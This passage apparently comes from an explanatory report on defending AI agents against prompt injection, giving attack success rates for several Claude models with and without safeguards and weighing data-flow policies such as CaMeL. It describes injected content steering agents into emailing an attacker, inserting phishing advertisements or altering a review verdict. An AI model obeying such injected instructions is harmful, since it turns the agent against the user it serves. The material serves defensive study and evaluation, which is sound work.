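Anthropic has published measurements with and without its safeguards. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

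| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The original safeguards did little to protect either model, while the improved ones stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded. The improved safeguards also made more difference than switching from Sonnet to Opus. The figures cover all the safeguards together, so they don't show how much each one contributed. Anthropic warned that even a 1 percent success rate is a meaningful risk.

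Results also depend heavily on the setting and on the attacker's persistence. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

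Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injections.

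It is unclear how much of this comes from probes. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. A longer version in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* adds that the attack success rate drops to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's own training with injection probes and Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent. That figure covers all three defences together, and the Gray Swan results suggest that the model itself has improved a lot.

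A model can also do well on one benchmark while getting worse elsewhere. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success rate then seen on Gray Swan's benchmark. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critical reading from the Norwegian research institute Simula, points out that the same card shows the model and its safeguards becoming less effective at blocking injections. It criticises the card for giving this decline little prominence beneath a reassuring headline.

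### Limiting what the agent may do

Some designs limit the damage an injection can do if it fools the model. CaMeL, published in 2025, is the best-known example. Software outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against written policies. Wang, Zou and colleagues describe its policy for sending email, which requires that the recipients come from the user and that each has permission to read the message's contents.

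Such a policy needs neither a detector nor access to activations, and an attacker can't get around it by finding better wording. It would also stop some of the parameter attacks that CounterSteer lets through. CaMeL's policy would block an email to the attacker's address even if the injection had fully succeeded in making the model try to send it.

A filter or a probe might also catch attacks that a data-flow policy would allow, because some attacks leave the flow of data unchanged. For example, an injection could get the agent to add an advertisement for a phishing site to an email that the user wanted to send, to the recipient the user chose. Policies can also interfere with legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to write to whatever address a document gives, the recipient doesn't come from the user, so a strict version of the rule would presumably block the email. And a data-flow policy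 can do little to protect a task such as reviewing a paper, where an attacker wants to change the verdict and the agent calls no risky tools.
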